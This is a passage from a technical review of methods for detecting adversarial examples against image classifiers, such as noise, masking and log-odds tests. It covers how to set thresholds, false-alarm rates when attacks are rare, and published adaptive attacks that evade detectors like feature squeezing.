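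In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) applied their test to changes in the network. They made slightly altered copies of the model, for example by inverting the activation of a few random neurons, and kept only those that retained at least 90% of the original's accuracy. By inverting activations, they caught 96.4% of adversarial examples on MNIST after an average of 74 runs, and 90.6% on CIFAR-10 after an average of 86.

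Both papers count any misclassified input as adversarial, including unmodified images that the model gets wrong. The labels of these images change about as often as those of attacks. At the highest alteration rate on CIFAR-10, the label changed in 7% of the altered models for correctly classified images, 36% for FGSM examples, 41% for CW examples and 40% for unmodified images that the model misclassified. A flip-rate detector can therefore hardly tell attacks from ordinary errors, and under the usual definition of an adversarial example, every ordinary error it rejects is a false positive.

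### The log-odds test

Counting label changes ignores any movement too small to change the label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured that movement for every class separately. Their test has five steps:

1. Run the model on the input. Let y be the predicted class. For every other class z, record the gap between the logits, f_z − f_y, which is negative because y is ahead.
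2. Add random noise to the input, run the model again and record how far each gap has shifted.
3. Standardise each shift. Subtract the average shift for that pair of classes on clean images of class y, and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and average the standardised shifts.
5. Reject the input if the average for any class z exceeds the threshold for that pair of classes.

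The gap f_z − f_y is the logarithm of the ratio between the two softmax probabilities, which is why it is called "log-odds". A detector can also compute it from softmax outputs if they aren't rounded too coarsely.

In the earlier example of an attacked truck photograph that the model labels "frog", the logits might be 9 for frog, 6 for truck and 2 for ship, with averages of 7, 6.5 and 2.5 under noise. The gap between the truck and frog logits then moves from −3 to −0.5, and the gap between ship and frog from −7 to −4.5, so both shift by 2.5. On clean frog images, however, noise shifts the truck gap by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the ship gap by 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The standardised shifts are therefore 4 for truck and 1.5 for ship. If both thresholds are 3, the detector rejects the input because of the truck shift, although the model still labels the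 noisy copies "frog".

The same numbers can be used to guess the true class. The guess is the class whose shift exceeds its threshold by the most, which here is "truck". This works because noise partly undoes the attack and moves the output back towards the original class. In the experiments, noise raised the probability of that class faster than that of any other, but generally not enough to make it the top prediction. Using the top prediction on the noisy copy as the label would therefore often have failed.

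Roth and colleagues tested the method mainly on PGD attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, with L∞ limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, their best network caught 99.1% of adversarial examples with a false positive rate of 0.2%, and a small four-layer network caught 93.8% with a false positive rate of 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks, detection rates ranged from 99.6% to 99.9%, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. These detection rates are far higher than feature squeezing's 55% for iterative L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. An L2 CW attack was somewhat harder to detect, with a detection rate of 91.6% and a false positive rate of 4.8%.

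The correction also worked well. PGD reduced the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network from 96.2% to 2.6%, and correcting the labels of rejected inputs raised it to 92.7%. With the correction, accuracy on clean images was 96.0%. For these results, the correction used a small additional classifier, trained on PGD examples, that takes the standardised shifts as input. On CW examples, corrected accuracy was 77.9% with a different network. Roth and colleagues describe the detection test itself as independent of the attack, but they chose its thresholds using both adversarial and natural examples.

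### Why noise exposes these examples

Wang, Dong and colleagues explained their results by supposing that adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between two classes, so that a small disturbance pushes them back across it. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial examples were on average farther from the nearest boundary than natural images, with L2 distances of 0.37 and 0.27 respectively. They concluded that an adversarial example lies in a narrow cone surrounded on most sides by the original class, so random noise tends to move the output towards that class.

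The two explanations probably apply to different attacks. DeepFool and CW minimise the perturbation, so they stop near the boundary. Roth and colleagues ran PGD for a fixed 20 steps, and the label typically changed 43% of the way from the original image to the final one, so most of the perturbation moved the image further into the wrong class.

The newest noise test, in Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), was applied to medical classifiers with a single output, the probability of disease. The detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the scan eight times and compares the median output with the output on the original scan. It flags the scan if the change exceeds twice the standard deviation of the change on clean scans. Across chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs,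 with three networks and four attacks, it caught an average of 94.8% of successful adversarial examples, with 3.0% false positives. The average for the weakest combination of network and dataset was 89.0%.

The test conditions were favourable, though. The iterative attacks stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, and dropout also did best against BIM when the attack stopped at that point. The FGSM, BIM and PGD perturbations were no larger than 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. With only two classes, an image that noise pushes out of the wrong class can land only in the right one. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that a noise-resistant attack is difficult to create, but they didn't try to create one. Roth and colleagues had already created one in 2019, and it cut the detection rate of their own best CIFAR-10 network to 71%.

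### Stable under noise but easy to flip

An attacker can beat a noise test by averaging over many noisy copies while searching for a perturbation. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, accepted this and looked for a second requirement that such an attacker would then violate. Their detector applies two tests:

- **Stability under noise.** Add Gaussian noise to the input and compute the L1 distance between the two softmax outputs. Reject the input if the distance is too large.
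- **Ease of flipping.** Attack the input with PGD and count the steps until the label changes. Reject the input if this takes too many steps.

The second test treats vulnerability to attack as a sign that an image is genuine, because ordinary images are easy to attack. They are also stable under noise, and the geometry of high-dimensional inputs explains how both can be true. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it an L2 distance of about 39 in total, but typically only about 0.1 along any one direction. If a flat class boundary lies at a distance of 1, noise is very unlikely to cross it, since that would take a ten-standard-deviation movement towards the boundary. An attacker who knows the direction can reach the same boundary by moving the image a total distance of only 1.

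Yu and colleagues expected the two requirements to conflict. For the image to withstand noise, the attacker has to push it deep into the wrong class. PGD then needs more steps to move it out again, so the image fails the second test. If the attacker keeps the image near the boundary so that it is easy to flip, noise is more likely to disturb it.

When an attacker optimised ImageNet images to pass the noise test, the images became as stable under noise as real ones after about 100 steps, but from almost the same point they began to need more steps to flip to another class. The same trade-off appeared when the attacker tried to pass both the noise test and a test based on how many steps it takes to flip an image to a chosen class. With a small step size, the noise test caught 59% of the PGD attacks and the flipping test caught 21%. With a step size ten times larger, the noise test caught 7%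 and the flipping test caught 72%. Each test had a false positive rate of 20%.

When attackers did not know about the detector and were held to an L∞ limit of 0.03 on ImageNet, the combined detector caught 97.6% of PGD and 98.1% of CW examples at a false positive rate of 5%. Feature squeezing caught 66.9% and 30.4%. Yu and colleagues also designed attacks to pass both tests. Against the strongest of these, with a limit of 0.1, the combined detector caught 49% at a false positive rate of 20% and 26% at 10%, while feature squeezing caught almost none. A detector that rejects one legitimate image in five and misses about half the attacks is hard to use, and other researchers later defeated this one with stronger attacks.

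On CIFAR-10, the worst-case figures fell to 37% and 19%. The CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise, and because each image has just 3,072 values, natural images lie relatively further from a decision boundary. Both assumptions behind the design hold less well on small images, and Yu and colleagues advise against using the method where those assumptions fail.

Some detectors reverse the flipping test, attacking the incoming image and rejecting it if its label changes too easily. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes several. Their rule suits attacks such as CW, whose examples lie just across a boundary, while Yu and colleagues' rule targets examples that an attacker has hardened against noise. A low step count is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows which kind of attack to expect. Morimoto and colleagues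 use the flipping step to recover the original label. Once a detector has flagged an input, their method pushes it away from its current class until the label changes, and takes the new label as the original one. They expected this to be harder for examples far from the boundary.

### Masking one patch at a time

Noise changes every pixel a little. A mask removes one patch completely and leaves the rest untouched. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image and run the model at each position. They call their score sliding-mask confidence entropy:

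H = (1/n) Σᵢ ( −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ )

Here n is the number of mask positions and pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j with the mask at position i. The inner sum is the entropy of one output, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and log₂ 10, or about 3.32, when ten classes have equal probability. The detector rejects the image if the average entropy exceeds a threshold, 0.1 by default. This threshold is strict, since an entropy of 0.1 corresponds to a confidence of about 98.7% when two classes share all the probability.

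The formula for Li and colleagues' score never compares one output with another, although they present the score as a measure of how much confidence and labels change as the mask moves. If the model outputs (1, 0) at half the positions and (0, 1) at the other half, dropout's U would be 0.5, but H is 0 because every output assigns probability 1 to one class. If the model outputs (0.5, 0.5) at every position, U is 0 and H is 1. The method is therefore closer to rejecting inputs with low confidence, averaged over masked copies, than to measuring disagreement.

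Its results on CIFAR-10 fit this interpretation. The table covers a 7 × 7 mask and a ResNet-18 network with 96% accuracy. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and detection rates, given equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

| Attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% |
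| BIM | 81% | 56% |

The score works best on JSMA and DeepFool, which tend to leave the model unsure, and is close to useless on BIM, which makes the model confidently wrong. These figures are optimistic because Li and colleagues picked the best threshold for each attack separately, which an operator can't do.

The method also depends on an accurate classifier. Replacing the network with a version that was only 80.8% accurate lowered the share of all images judged correctly from 96% to 78% for JSMA and from 85.5% to 65% for FGSM. A weaker model is also uncertain about many clean images, so clean and adversarial images overlap more. The 7 × 7 mask generally did better than 3 × 3 or 9 × 9 masks. A small mask may cover too little of the perturbation, and a large one hides parts of the object that the model uses to classify it.

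### The cost of repeated runs

Feature squeezing with three altered copies needs four model runs per input. Most of the methods in this section need many more, and some need access to the model that an outside operator may not have.

| Method | Model runs per input | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with a median | 9 | Outputs |
| Sliding mask | 16 positions in the published illustration | Outputs |
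| Dropout uncertainty | 30 to 50 | Control over units |
| Altered networks | 74 to 86 on average | Altered copies of the model |
| Log-odds test | 256 for each type and strength of noise | Logits or precise probabilities |
| Noise plus flipping | 2, then up to 1,200 attack steps on ImageNet | Gradients |

Noisy, masked and dropout runs don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once, and the delay can be shorter than the number of runs suggests. The total computation still grows in proportion to that number. Roth and colleagues found that they could use a single well-chosen type of noise and fewer samples without a large drop in performance, which made classification about ten times faster. Adding runs also brings diminishing returns, because halving the random error of an average takes four times as many runs.

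The attack steps in Yu and colleagues' detector must run one after another, and each requires a gradient calculation. On ImageNet, the noise test took 0.07 seconds per real image, and changing the prediction to a chosen class took 0.4 seconds. Changing it to any other class took 4.5 seconds, because the model was so confident on real images that this test needed a high step limit. PGD examples took only 0.14 seconds on the same test. Most of the computing time therefore goes to real images, which make up nearly all the traffic in ordinary use.

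## Setting the threshold and measuring detection on known attacks

The system rejects an input when its disagreement score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator computes the scores of legitimate inputs and picks a value that only a chosen share of them exceed. This requires no adversarial examples, so the threshold doesn't depend on a guess about which attacks will come.

Xu and colleagues set that share at 5% for feature squeezing. A common alternative is to choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on a mixture of legitimate and adversarial inputs. They decided against it because most inputs in real use are legitimate, so a detector that is accurate on a balanced mixture can still raise far too many false alarms in practice.

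### Choosing the cutoff and checking it

Suppose the operator has sorted the scores of n legitimate inputs from lowest to highest and wants a false positive rate of α. The rule in *A Few Large Shifts* takes as its threshold the score in position

k = ⌈ (n + 1)(1 − α) ⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 1,000 images and a target of 5%, k is 951, so 49 of the images score above the threshold. A new legitimate input then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it, provided that it comes from the same source as the first 1,000. The rule also gives the smallest usable sample. For a target of 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 images, and with exactly 999 the threshold is simply the highest score among them.

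The 5% is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. A sample that happens to contain too few high-scoring images produces a threshold that is too low. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) uses a stricter rule that limits the chance of setting the threshold too low to 5%. It aims for a false positive rate of 0.1% and sets the threshold from 50,000 normal images. Its rule leaves about 38 of those images above the threshold, compared with about 50 under the simpler rule.

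The operator then has to measure the false positive rate on different images, because the threshold was chosen to give the target rate on the first set. *A Few Large Shifts* used 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to measure the rate. The target was 5%, and the measured rate was 5.58%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.98% to 6.25%.

A threshold can also fail when the inputs change. Wan and Yang set thresholds on ImageNet photographs, aiming to reject 0.5% of normal images, and then applied them to satellite images. GeoLID, a detector that uses hidden layers, rejected 57% of the normal satellite images. Resetting its threshold on 3,000 satellite images reduced this to 0.2%, but the detection rate also fell, from 84% to 29%. The change of images affected feature squeezing less. It rejected 0.45% of normal satellite images at the old threshold and 0.15% at the new one,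 but it detected only 39% and 35% of the attacks.

### A threshold of 0.0029 and one of 1.9997

The same 5% rule gave a threshold of 0.0029 for feature squeezing on MNIST and 1.9997 for the 1-bit filter on CIFAR-10, where the filter ruins many legitimate images. With the second threshold, an adversarial example must score almost the maximum of 2 to be detected, but lowering the threshold would reject more legitimate images.

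Keeping more colour detail lowers the threshold but also leaves more of the attacker's perturbation in the copy. The figures below are for rounding alone, averaged over all the attacks Xu and colleagues ran.

| Bits per colour | CIFAR-10 threshold | CIFAR-10 detection rate | ImageNet threshold | ImageNet detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9997 | 1.3% | 1.9942 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 1.9967 | 2.2% | 1.9512 | 29.3% |
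| 3 | 1.7822 | 40.9% | 1.4417 | 75.1% |
| 4 | 0.7930 | 44.6% | 0.7996 | 66.4% |
| 5 | 0.3301 | 30.9% | 0.3528 | 60.6% |

For a fixed set of scores, a lower threshold makes the detector more sensitive, which is why Xu and colleagues write that a lower threshold is always preferable. But an alteration with a lower threshold doesn't necessarily detect more attacks than other alterations. 5-bit rounding has the lowest threshold on both datasets, but it doesn't have the best detection rate on either.

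### The joint results

For their main test, Xu and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified images from each dataset with up to eleven attack configurations. They added an equal number of legitimate images, used half the collection to set the threshold and measured detection on the other half. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

| Dataset | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
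|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 0.942 |

The target false positive rate was 5% in every case, but the measured rate on ImageNet was 8.33%. With about 450 legitimate images to set the threshold and another 450 to check it, chance would usually keep the measured rate between 2% and 8%, so 8.33% is at the edge of what chance can explain. The detection rates are probably a little optimistic, because Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of altered copies and reported the one that detected the most attacks. Adversarial examples therefore influenced the design, though not the threshold.

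The averages also hide very large differences between attacks. The CIFAR-10 breakdown below includes the average size of each attack's perturbation. Ranges cover the two target classes that Xu and colleagues tried for each targeted attack.

| Attack | L∞ size | L2 size | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.86 | 20.8% |
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.37 | 55.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.028 | 0.24 | 77.4% |
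| JSMA | 0.90 | 4.95–5.49 | 83.7–88.5% |
| CW, L∞ version | 0.012–0.014 | 0.45–0.53 | 98.1–100% |
| CW, L2 version | 0.034–0.042 | 0.29–0.36 | 100% |
| CW, L0 version | 0.65–0.71 | 2.10–2.53 | 98.1–100% |

Six of the eleven configurations are versions of CW, the attack that feature squeezing detects best. If FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, JSMA and CW each counted equally, the average detection rate would be about 68% instead of 84.53%. The sample for each attack is also small. The two lowest rates come from detecting 10 of 48 FGSM examples and 22 of 40 BIM examples, so the true rates could plausibly be 12% to 34% for FGSM and 40% to 69% for BIM. Both ranges are still far below the results for CW.

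### Does perturbation size explain the misses?

Like the CIFAR-10 perturbation sizes, the ImageNet results count against Xu and colleagues' suggestion that BIM escapes detection because its perturbations are larger than CW's. BIM again had the smallest L∞ size of all the attacks, at 0.004, yet more than a third of its examples escaped detection. The L0 version of CW made far larger changes in both L∞ and L2, and the detector caught nearly all of its examples.

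Perturbation size does matter when the attack stays the same and only its strength changes. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, attacked the same models and joint detectors, with the same thresholds, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For CW, they raised κ, the margin by which the wrong class's logit must exceed the others, and for BIM, they raised the perturbation limit. They did not optimize either attack to produce a low disagreement score.

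At κ = 10, the value in the original experiments, no targeted CW example got past the CIFAR-10 detector, which agrees with the 100% detection rate in the table. But 32% of untargeted CW attacks, which Xu and colleagues had not tested, succeeded at the same setting. At κ = 50, 94% to 98% of attacks succeeded, and at κ = 70 all did. Untargeted BIM reached 100% success with an average L∞ perturbation of 0.070, about nine times the size in the original tests.

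The likely reason is that altering the copy removes only part of the perturbation. If the wrong class barely leads, losing that part changes the label. If it leads by 50, the rest of the perturbation can still leave it with a probability close to 1. Both outputs are then almost identical, so the score is near 0. This would also explain why BIM, which keeps changing the input after the label has changed, is harder to detect than the size of its perturbation suggests.

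The stronger attacks needed larger perturbations. At κ = 50 the untargeted CW perturbations had an average L∞ size of 0.13, about four times the usual limit of 8/255, and the BIM perturbations that always passed were about twice that limit. Sharma and Chen judged the CIFAR-10 images to be only minimally distorted. On MNIST, BIM needed clearly visible changes of about 0.9, but CW with κ = 40 still succeeded on 87% to 100% of digits. They also checked which settings evaded the detector, which an attacker with no feedback couldn't do. But an attacker can raise κ without knowing anything about the detector, so a detection rate for CW is hard to interpret without the value of κ.

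### False alarms when attacks are rare

Half of the images in these tests were adversarial. In ordinary use, almost none are. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are successful adversarial examples, and its detector performs exactly as feature squeezing did on CIFAR-10:

- False alarms: 999,900 × 4.93% ≈ 49,300
- Detections: 100 × 84.53% ≈ 85

Only about one alarm in 580 is real. In the balanced test, the same detector would have been right about 94% of the time when it raised an alarm. Nothing about the detector has changed between the two cases. If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

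πD / ( πD + (1 − π)F )

For half the alarms to be real in this example, F would have to fall to about 0.0085%, or about one false alarm in 12,000 legitimate inputs. A test with 550 legitimate images can't establish a rate that low. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, the test would need about 35,000 legitimate images to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below 0.0085%.

Accuracy on balanced data is even less informative. *FeatureLens*, which classifies images by statistics such as their frequency content, reached 99.75% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of clean images and FGSM examples. That accuracy is compatible with any false positive rate from 0 to 0.5%, or between 0 and 5,000 false alarms per million clean images.

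A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but also misses more attacks. Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off when they compared feature squeezing with MagNet, a 2017 detector by Meng and Chen. MagNet also compares the model's outputs on an image and a filtered copy, but its filter is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild legitimate images. To make the comparison fair, Xu and colleagues adjusted their thresholds until their false positive rates matched MagNet's.

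| Dataset | False positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

A trained filter helped on simple digits but not on colour photographs. In the example with a million inputs, the stricter CIFAR-10 threshold cuts feature squeezing's false alarms from 49,300 to about 12,800 and its detections from 85 to 62. MagNet would catch 50 attacks with the same number of false alarms. About one feature-squeezing alarm in 200 would now be a real attack, which is better, but a person checking every alarm would still spend nearly all their time on legitimate inputs.

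One way around this is to judge inputs in groups. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of inputs differs from a set of clean ones by comparing their values in a late hidden layer. It sets the threshold by shuffling the two sets together many times and recording how large a difference arises by chance. The test batches held 10 to 80 inputs, of which 20% to 100% were adversarial. If 100 inputs per million were adversarial, only about one in a thousand random batches of 10 would contain an adversarial example, so the approach suits attacks that arrive together, for instance from a single client.

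### What AUROC leaves out

Many papers don't set a threshold and report only the AUROC, which averages the detection rate over every false positive rate, including ones no operator would accept.

A detector can have an AUROC well above chance and still catch no attacks at a low false positive rate. Suppose that every adversarial example scores higher than 71% of legitimate inputs and lower than the other 29%. The AUROC is 0.71, but a threshold that rejects the top 5% of legitimate inputs catches none of the attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report something close to this on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Against a CW-style attack designed with knowledge of their detector, the detector had an AUROC of 0.715 but caught only 2.4% of the examples at a false positive rate of 5%, fewer than the 5% that rejecting inputs at random would catch on average.

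A detector with a high AUROC can have the same problem. Feature squeezing had an AUROC of 0.994 on MNIST but missed a fifth of successful attacks at a false positive rate of 0.40%. Detection at strict thresholds depends on the few legitimate inputs with the highest scores, which hardly affect the AUROC. Wan and Yang therefore also report the area under just the part of the curve with false positive rates up to 0.1%. The detection rate at one or two stated false positive rates is usually more useful to an operator.

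### Attacks that fail

Some attacked images don't fool the model. On MNIST, FGSM succeeded on only 46 of 100 digits. The failed examples need a separate count, because each way of grouping them with other examples distorts a different measurement.

Counting failed adversarial examples as adversarial lowers the detection rate, because they have usually moved the model's output less and so have smaller scores. At the strict MNIST threshold, feature squeezing's rate would fall from 78.75% to 69.08%. On CIFAR-10, where most attacks succeeded, it would fall only from 61.88% to 60.87%. If failed examples are counted as legitimate inputs instead, detecting them counts as a false positive, even though it is a useful early warning. The joint detectors rejected 20% to 25% of failed examples, well above their false positive rates.

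The worst way to score a detector is to credit it whenever an attack fails for any reason, because weak attacks would then make every detector look good. For example, a detector that never raised an alarm would appear to stop 54% of FGSM attacks on MNIST, since that share of the attacks fails anyway.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors are still compared against feature squeezing, but papers run it so differently that their figures are hard to compare. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a single copy, made with a 2 × 2 median filter, and sets the threshold at a false positive rate of 20%, while Wan and Yang aim for 0.1%. *KoALA* (2025) counts a detection only if the detector accepted the sample before the attack. It found feature squeezing weak against FGSM and CW on CIFAR-10, and MagNet weak against PGD. The CW result contradicts the near-perfect one from 2017,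 though *KoALA* used a perturbation limit of 2/255 and a different network, which may explain some of the gap.

Wan and Yang's comparison is the most informative about strict thresholds. They protected CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to written class names, and limited perturbations to 3/255. They set every detector's threshold on the same 50,000 normal images, measured false alarms on another 100,000, and tested every detector against the same attacks. The attacks were PGD with 40 steps and with 100 steps, two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks.

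Feature squeezing caught between 21% and 37% of the successful examples, with a false positive rate of 0.079%. VoteAlign, which uses three of CLIP's internal layers, caught at least 99.5% of the examples from every attack, with a false positive rate of 0.027%. In the example with a million inputs, VoteAlign would produce about 270 false alarms and 100 detections, so more than a quarter of the alarms would be real.

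Reading hidden layers can't fully explain VoteAlign's lead, because GeoLID also reads them but did worse than feature squeezing on four of the five attacks. VoteAlign also had an advantage in training, since it learned from 8,000 pairs of clean and PGD-attacked images with the same perturbation limit as the test, while feature squeezing learned from no attacks. TTP, which pads the image with a border and measures the effect, caught 96% of the 40-step PGD examples but only 59% of those from one of the self-adjusting versions. All the attacks targeted only the classifier, so the comparison doesn't cover an attacker who knows about VoteAlign.

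*A Few Large Shifts* compared its hidden-layer detector with Yu, Hu and colleagues' detector, which combines noise with a test of how easily the label flips. On CIFAR-10, the older detector had an AUROC of 0.586 for PGD and 0.536 for AutoAttack, barely above chance. The new one reached 0.9999 for AutoAttack. But both detectors scored 0.96 against Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients. CIFAR-10's small images suit the older method poorly. *A Few Large Shifts* also ran adaptive attacks on its own detector, which lost most of its protection at a 5% false positive rate, but didn't run them on the older one.

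The comparison in *FeatureLens* suggests that hidden layers may help most when the attack is familiar. One of its baselines measures how much perturbation it takes to change the model's prediction, and the other uses which hidden units are active. When training and testing used the same attack, the first classified 90% to 92% of images correctly and the second 98% to 99%. With different attacks, both fell to between 82% and 86%, and the hidden-layer method's lead shrank to about one percentage point on average. FeatureLens, which does not use the model, stayed above 92% on average. The study used no adaptive attacks. Zhou and colleagues tested one and report that their batch method withstood it, but neither study included a baseline that compares outputs on altered copies.

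Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested every detector in their comparison with an adaptive attack designed for that detector. Two of the existing detectors used only the model's outputs, and two used hidden layers. Each of these four missed between 97% and 100% of the successful adversarial examples on all three datasets.

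## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

A low disagreement score means only that the model gave similar answers on the input and its altered copies, and those answers can all be wrong. Suppose a model with three classes outputs (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) on an input and (0.20, 0.75, 0.05) on an altered copy, and the true class is the first. The L1 score is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.2, far below feature squeezing's CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402, so the detector accepts the input and the system returns the wrong label. A legitimate image of the second class could produce the same two outputs, so no threshold or distance measure can separate the two cases.

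An attacker who knows about the detector looks for an input that the model mislabels, whose score stays below the threshold, and whose perturbation stays within ε. Xu and colleagues describe this as much harder than fooling the model alone. The added difficulty depends on how the detector alters the input.

Carlini and Wagner examined a defence that blurs each image before classifying it, replacing every pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 window. Blurring removed the wrong label from 80% of the CW examples that only just fooled the model. However, an image classifier's own layers already perform this kind of averaging, so the blur and the model together form a slightly longer network, which has its own adversarial examples. When Carlini and Wagner attacked that longer network, they needed no larger perturbations than for the unprotected model. To evade a detector that compares outputs, an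 attacker must do more, because the model has to give the wrong answer on both the original image and the transformed one.

### Why standard attacks are easy to spot

Output-based detectors rely on adversarial examples being fragile. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) traced this fragility to what the standard attacks search for. They analysed the log-odds test, which measures how far noise shifts the predicted class's lead over the other classes. The CW attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the lead is tiny and noise easily reverses it, while PGD continues until the lead is abnormally large.

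As an invented example, suppose the logit for a legitimate image's predicted class leads by 6, and by 5.5 under noise, a shift of 0.5. A CW example might lead by 0.5 and then trail by 3, a shift of 3.5, and a PGD example might go from a lead of 20 to a lead of 12, a shift of 8. Both shifts are much larger than the legitimate image's. But a wrong class can also lead by 6 and still lead by 5.5 under noise, which gives the same shift as the legitimate image. CW and PGD rarely produce such examples because their objectives don't favour a lead of ordinary size.

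Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, compared standard adversarial examples with ones designed to resemble legitimate images, using the same CIFAR-10 network and the same L∞ limit of 8/255. Adding noise to the standard examples made the true class the most probable one over a range of noise strengths. For the designed examples, the true class was not the most probable at any strength, and the examples withstood noise nearly as well as legitimate images did. Their explanation is that a model can classify well even if noise doesn't easily undo its errors. Ordinary training rewards correct labels and does nothing to make wrong ones unstable.

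### The dispute over feature squeezing

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested feature squeezing against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the detector. They took 100 test images from each dataset, dropped those the model already misclassified, and ran untargeted attacks that tried to keep the L2 size of the perturbation small. They attacked rounding and median smoothing separately, then the detector that uses both. Nearly every attempt succeeded in all the tests, so it is more useful to compare how large the perturbations had to be.

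| What the attack had to overcome | MNIST, mean L2 | CIFAR-10, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2 × 2 median smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding alone (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The combined detector failed on 100% of the images in both datasets, although it roughly tripled the size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation is still very small, with an L2 size about a third of the 1.74 produced by shifting every value by the usual 8/255. On MNIST its L2 size is 4.76, the same as turning about 23 of the 784 pixels from black to white, which a person might well notice.

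In the CIFAR-10 figures, the combined detector appears easier to beat than rounding alone. It can't actually be easier, because an image that passes the combined detector usually has to be misclassified after rounding too. The search against rounding probably missed smaller perturbations. Rounding makes searching difficult because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the attack gets no information about which way to change the pixel. The perturbation sizes in the table are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs.

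The disagreement scores are stronger evidence against the detector than the sizes. On CIFAR-10 the adversarial examples had an average score of 0.168, lower than the legitimate images' average of 0.225, so a lower threshold would probably not have helped. On MNIST the adversarial examples averaged 0.209, below the threshold of 0.3076 that He and colleagues took from an early version of the detector.

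Xu and colleagues replied with tests on their own MNIST model, using their later threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier one. The attack by He and colleagues now succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, and on 44% and 24% for two choices of target class. It also took about 20 seconds per image, 60 times as long as ordinary CW. Their main objection was that the attack could change any pixel by any amount, and with that freedom anyone can turn one digit into another. The changes in the successful examples had an average L∞ size between 0.79 and 0.89. When Xu and colleagues clipped every change to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the untargeted success rate fell to 1% and the targeted rates to zero.

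The objection is fair, but clipping afterwards doesn't measure how well the detector holds up within the limit. The attack minimised L2 size without limiting individual pixels, so it could make large changes to a few of them, which clipping then cut by more than half. A search that stayed within 0.3 throughout could have spread the perturbation over more pixels and found examples that this attack missed. Tramèr and colleagues criticise a similar mismatch in the tests of another defence, which used attacks that minimise L2 as evidence about an L∞ limit. The experiment shows only that the true success rate at 0.3 is at least 1%.

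Sharma and Chen's EAD attack, which is related to CW but also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, evaded the detector in 80% of untargeted attempts at κ = 20, compared with 15% for CW. But the largest pixel change (L∞) in its successful examples averaged 0.92, so this result doesn't settle the MNIST question either.

The reply also covers only MNIST, the dataset that suits feature squeezing best, because Xu and colleagues had no version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack software. He and colleagues' perturbations on CIFAR-10 were small, but the detector they attacked lacked that filter. Sharma and Chen's stronger standard attacks got past the full detector, including the filter. Feature squeezing may therefore give some protection against an informed attacker on digits under a tight L∞ limit, but there is no good evidence that it does on colour photographs.

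### Making the detector unpredictable

An attacker who knows the alteration can search for an input that passes it, so a defender can choose the alteration at random. Xu and colleagues did this with the 1-bit filter, drawing its cutoff from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625. With no limit on the perturbation, the success rates of the adaptive attack on MNIST fell from 68%, 44% and 24% to about 17%, 16% and 8%.

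They then let the attacker prepare for three different cutoffs instead of one. The success rates rose again to 46.5%, 34.5% and 28.5%, the last of which is higher than against the fixed filter. The attacker needed larger perturbations to achieve this. In the untargeted case, their average L2 size grew from 2.80 to 3.63, and Xu and colleagues judged many of the images unrecognisable. Three cutoffs only roughly approximate a whole distribution, and a more thorough attacker might do better.

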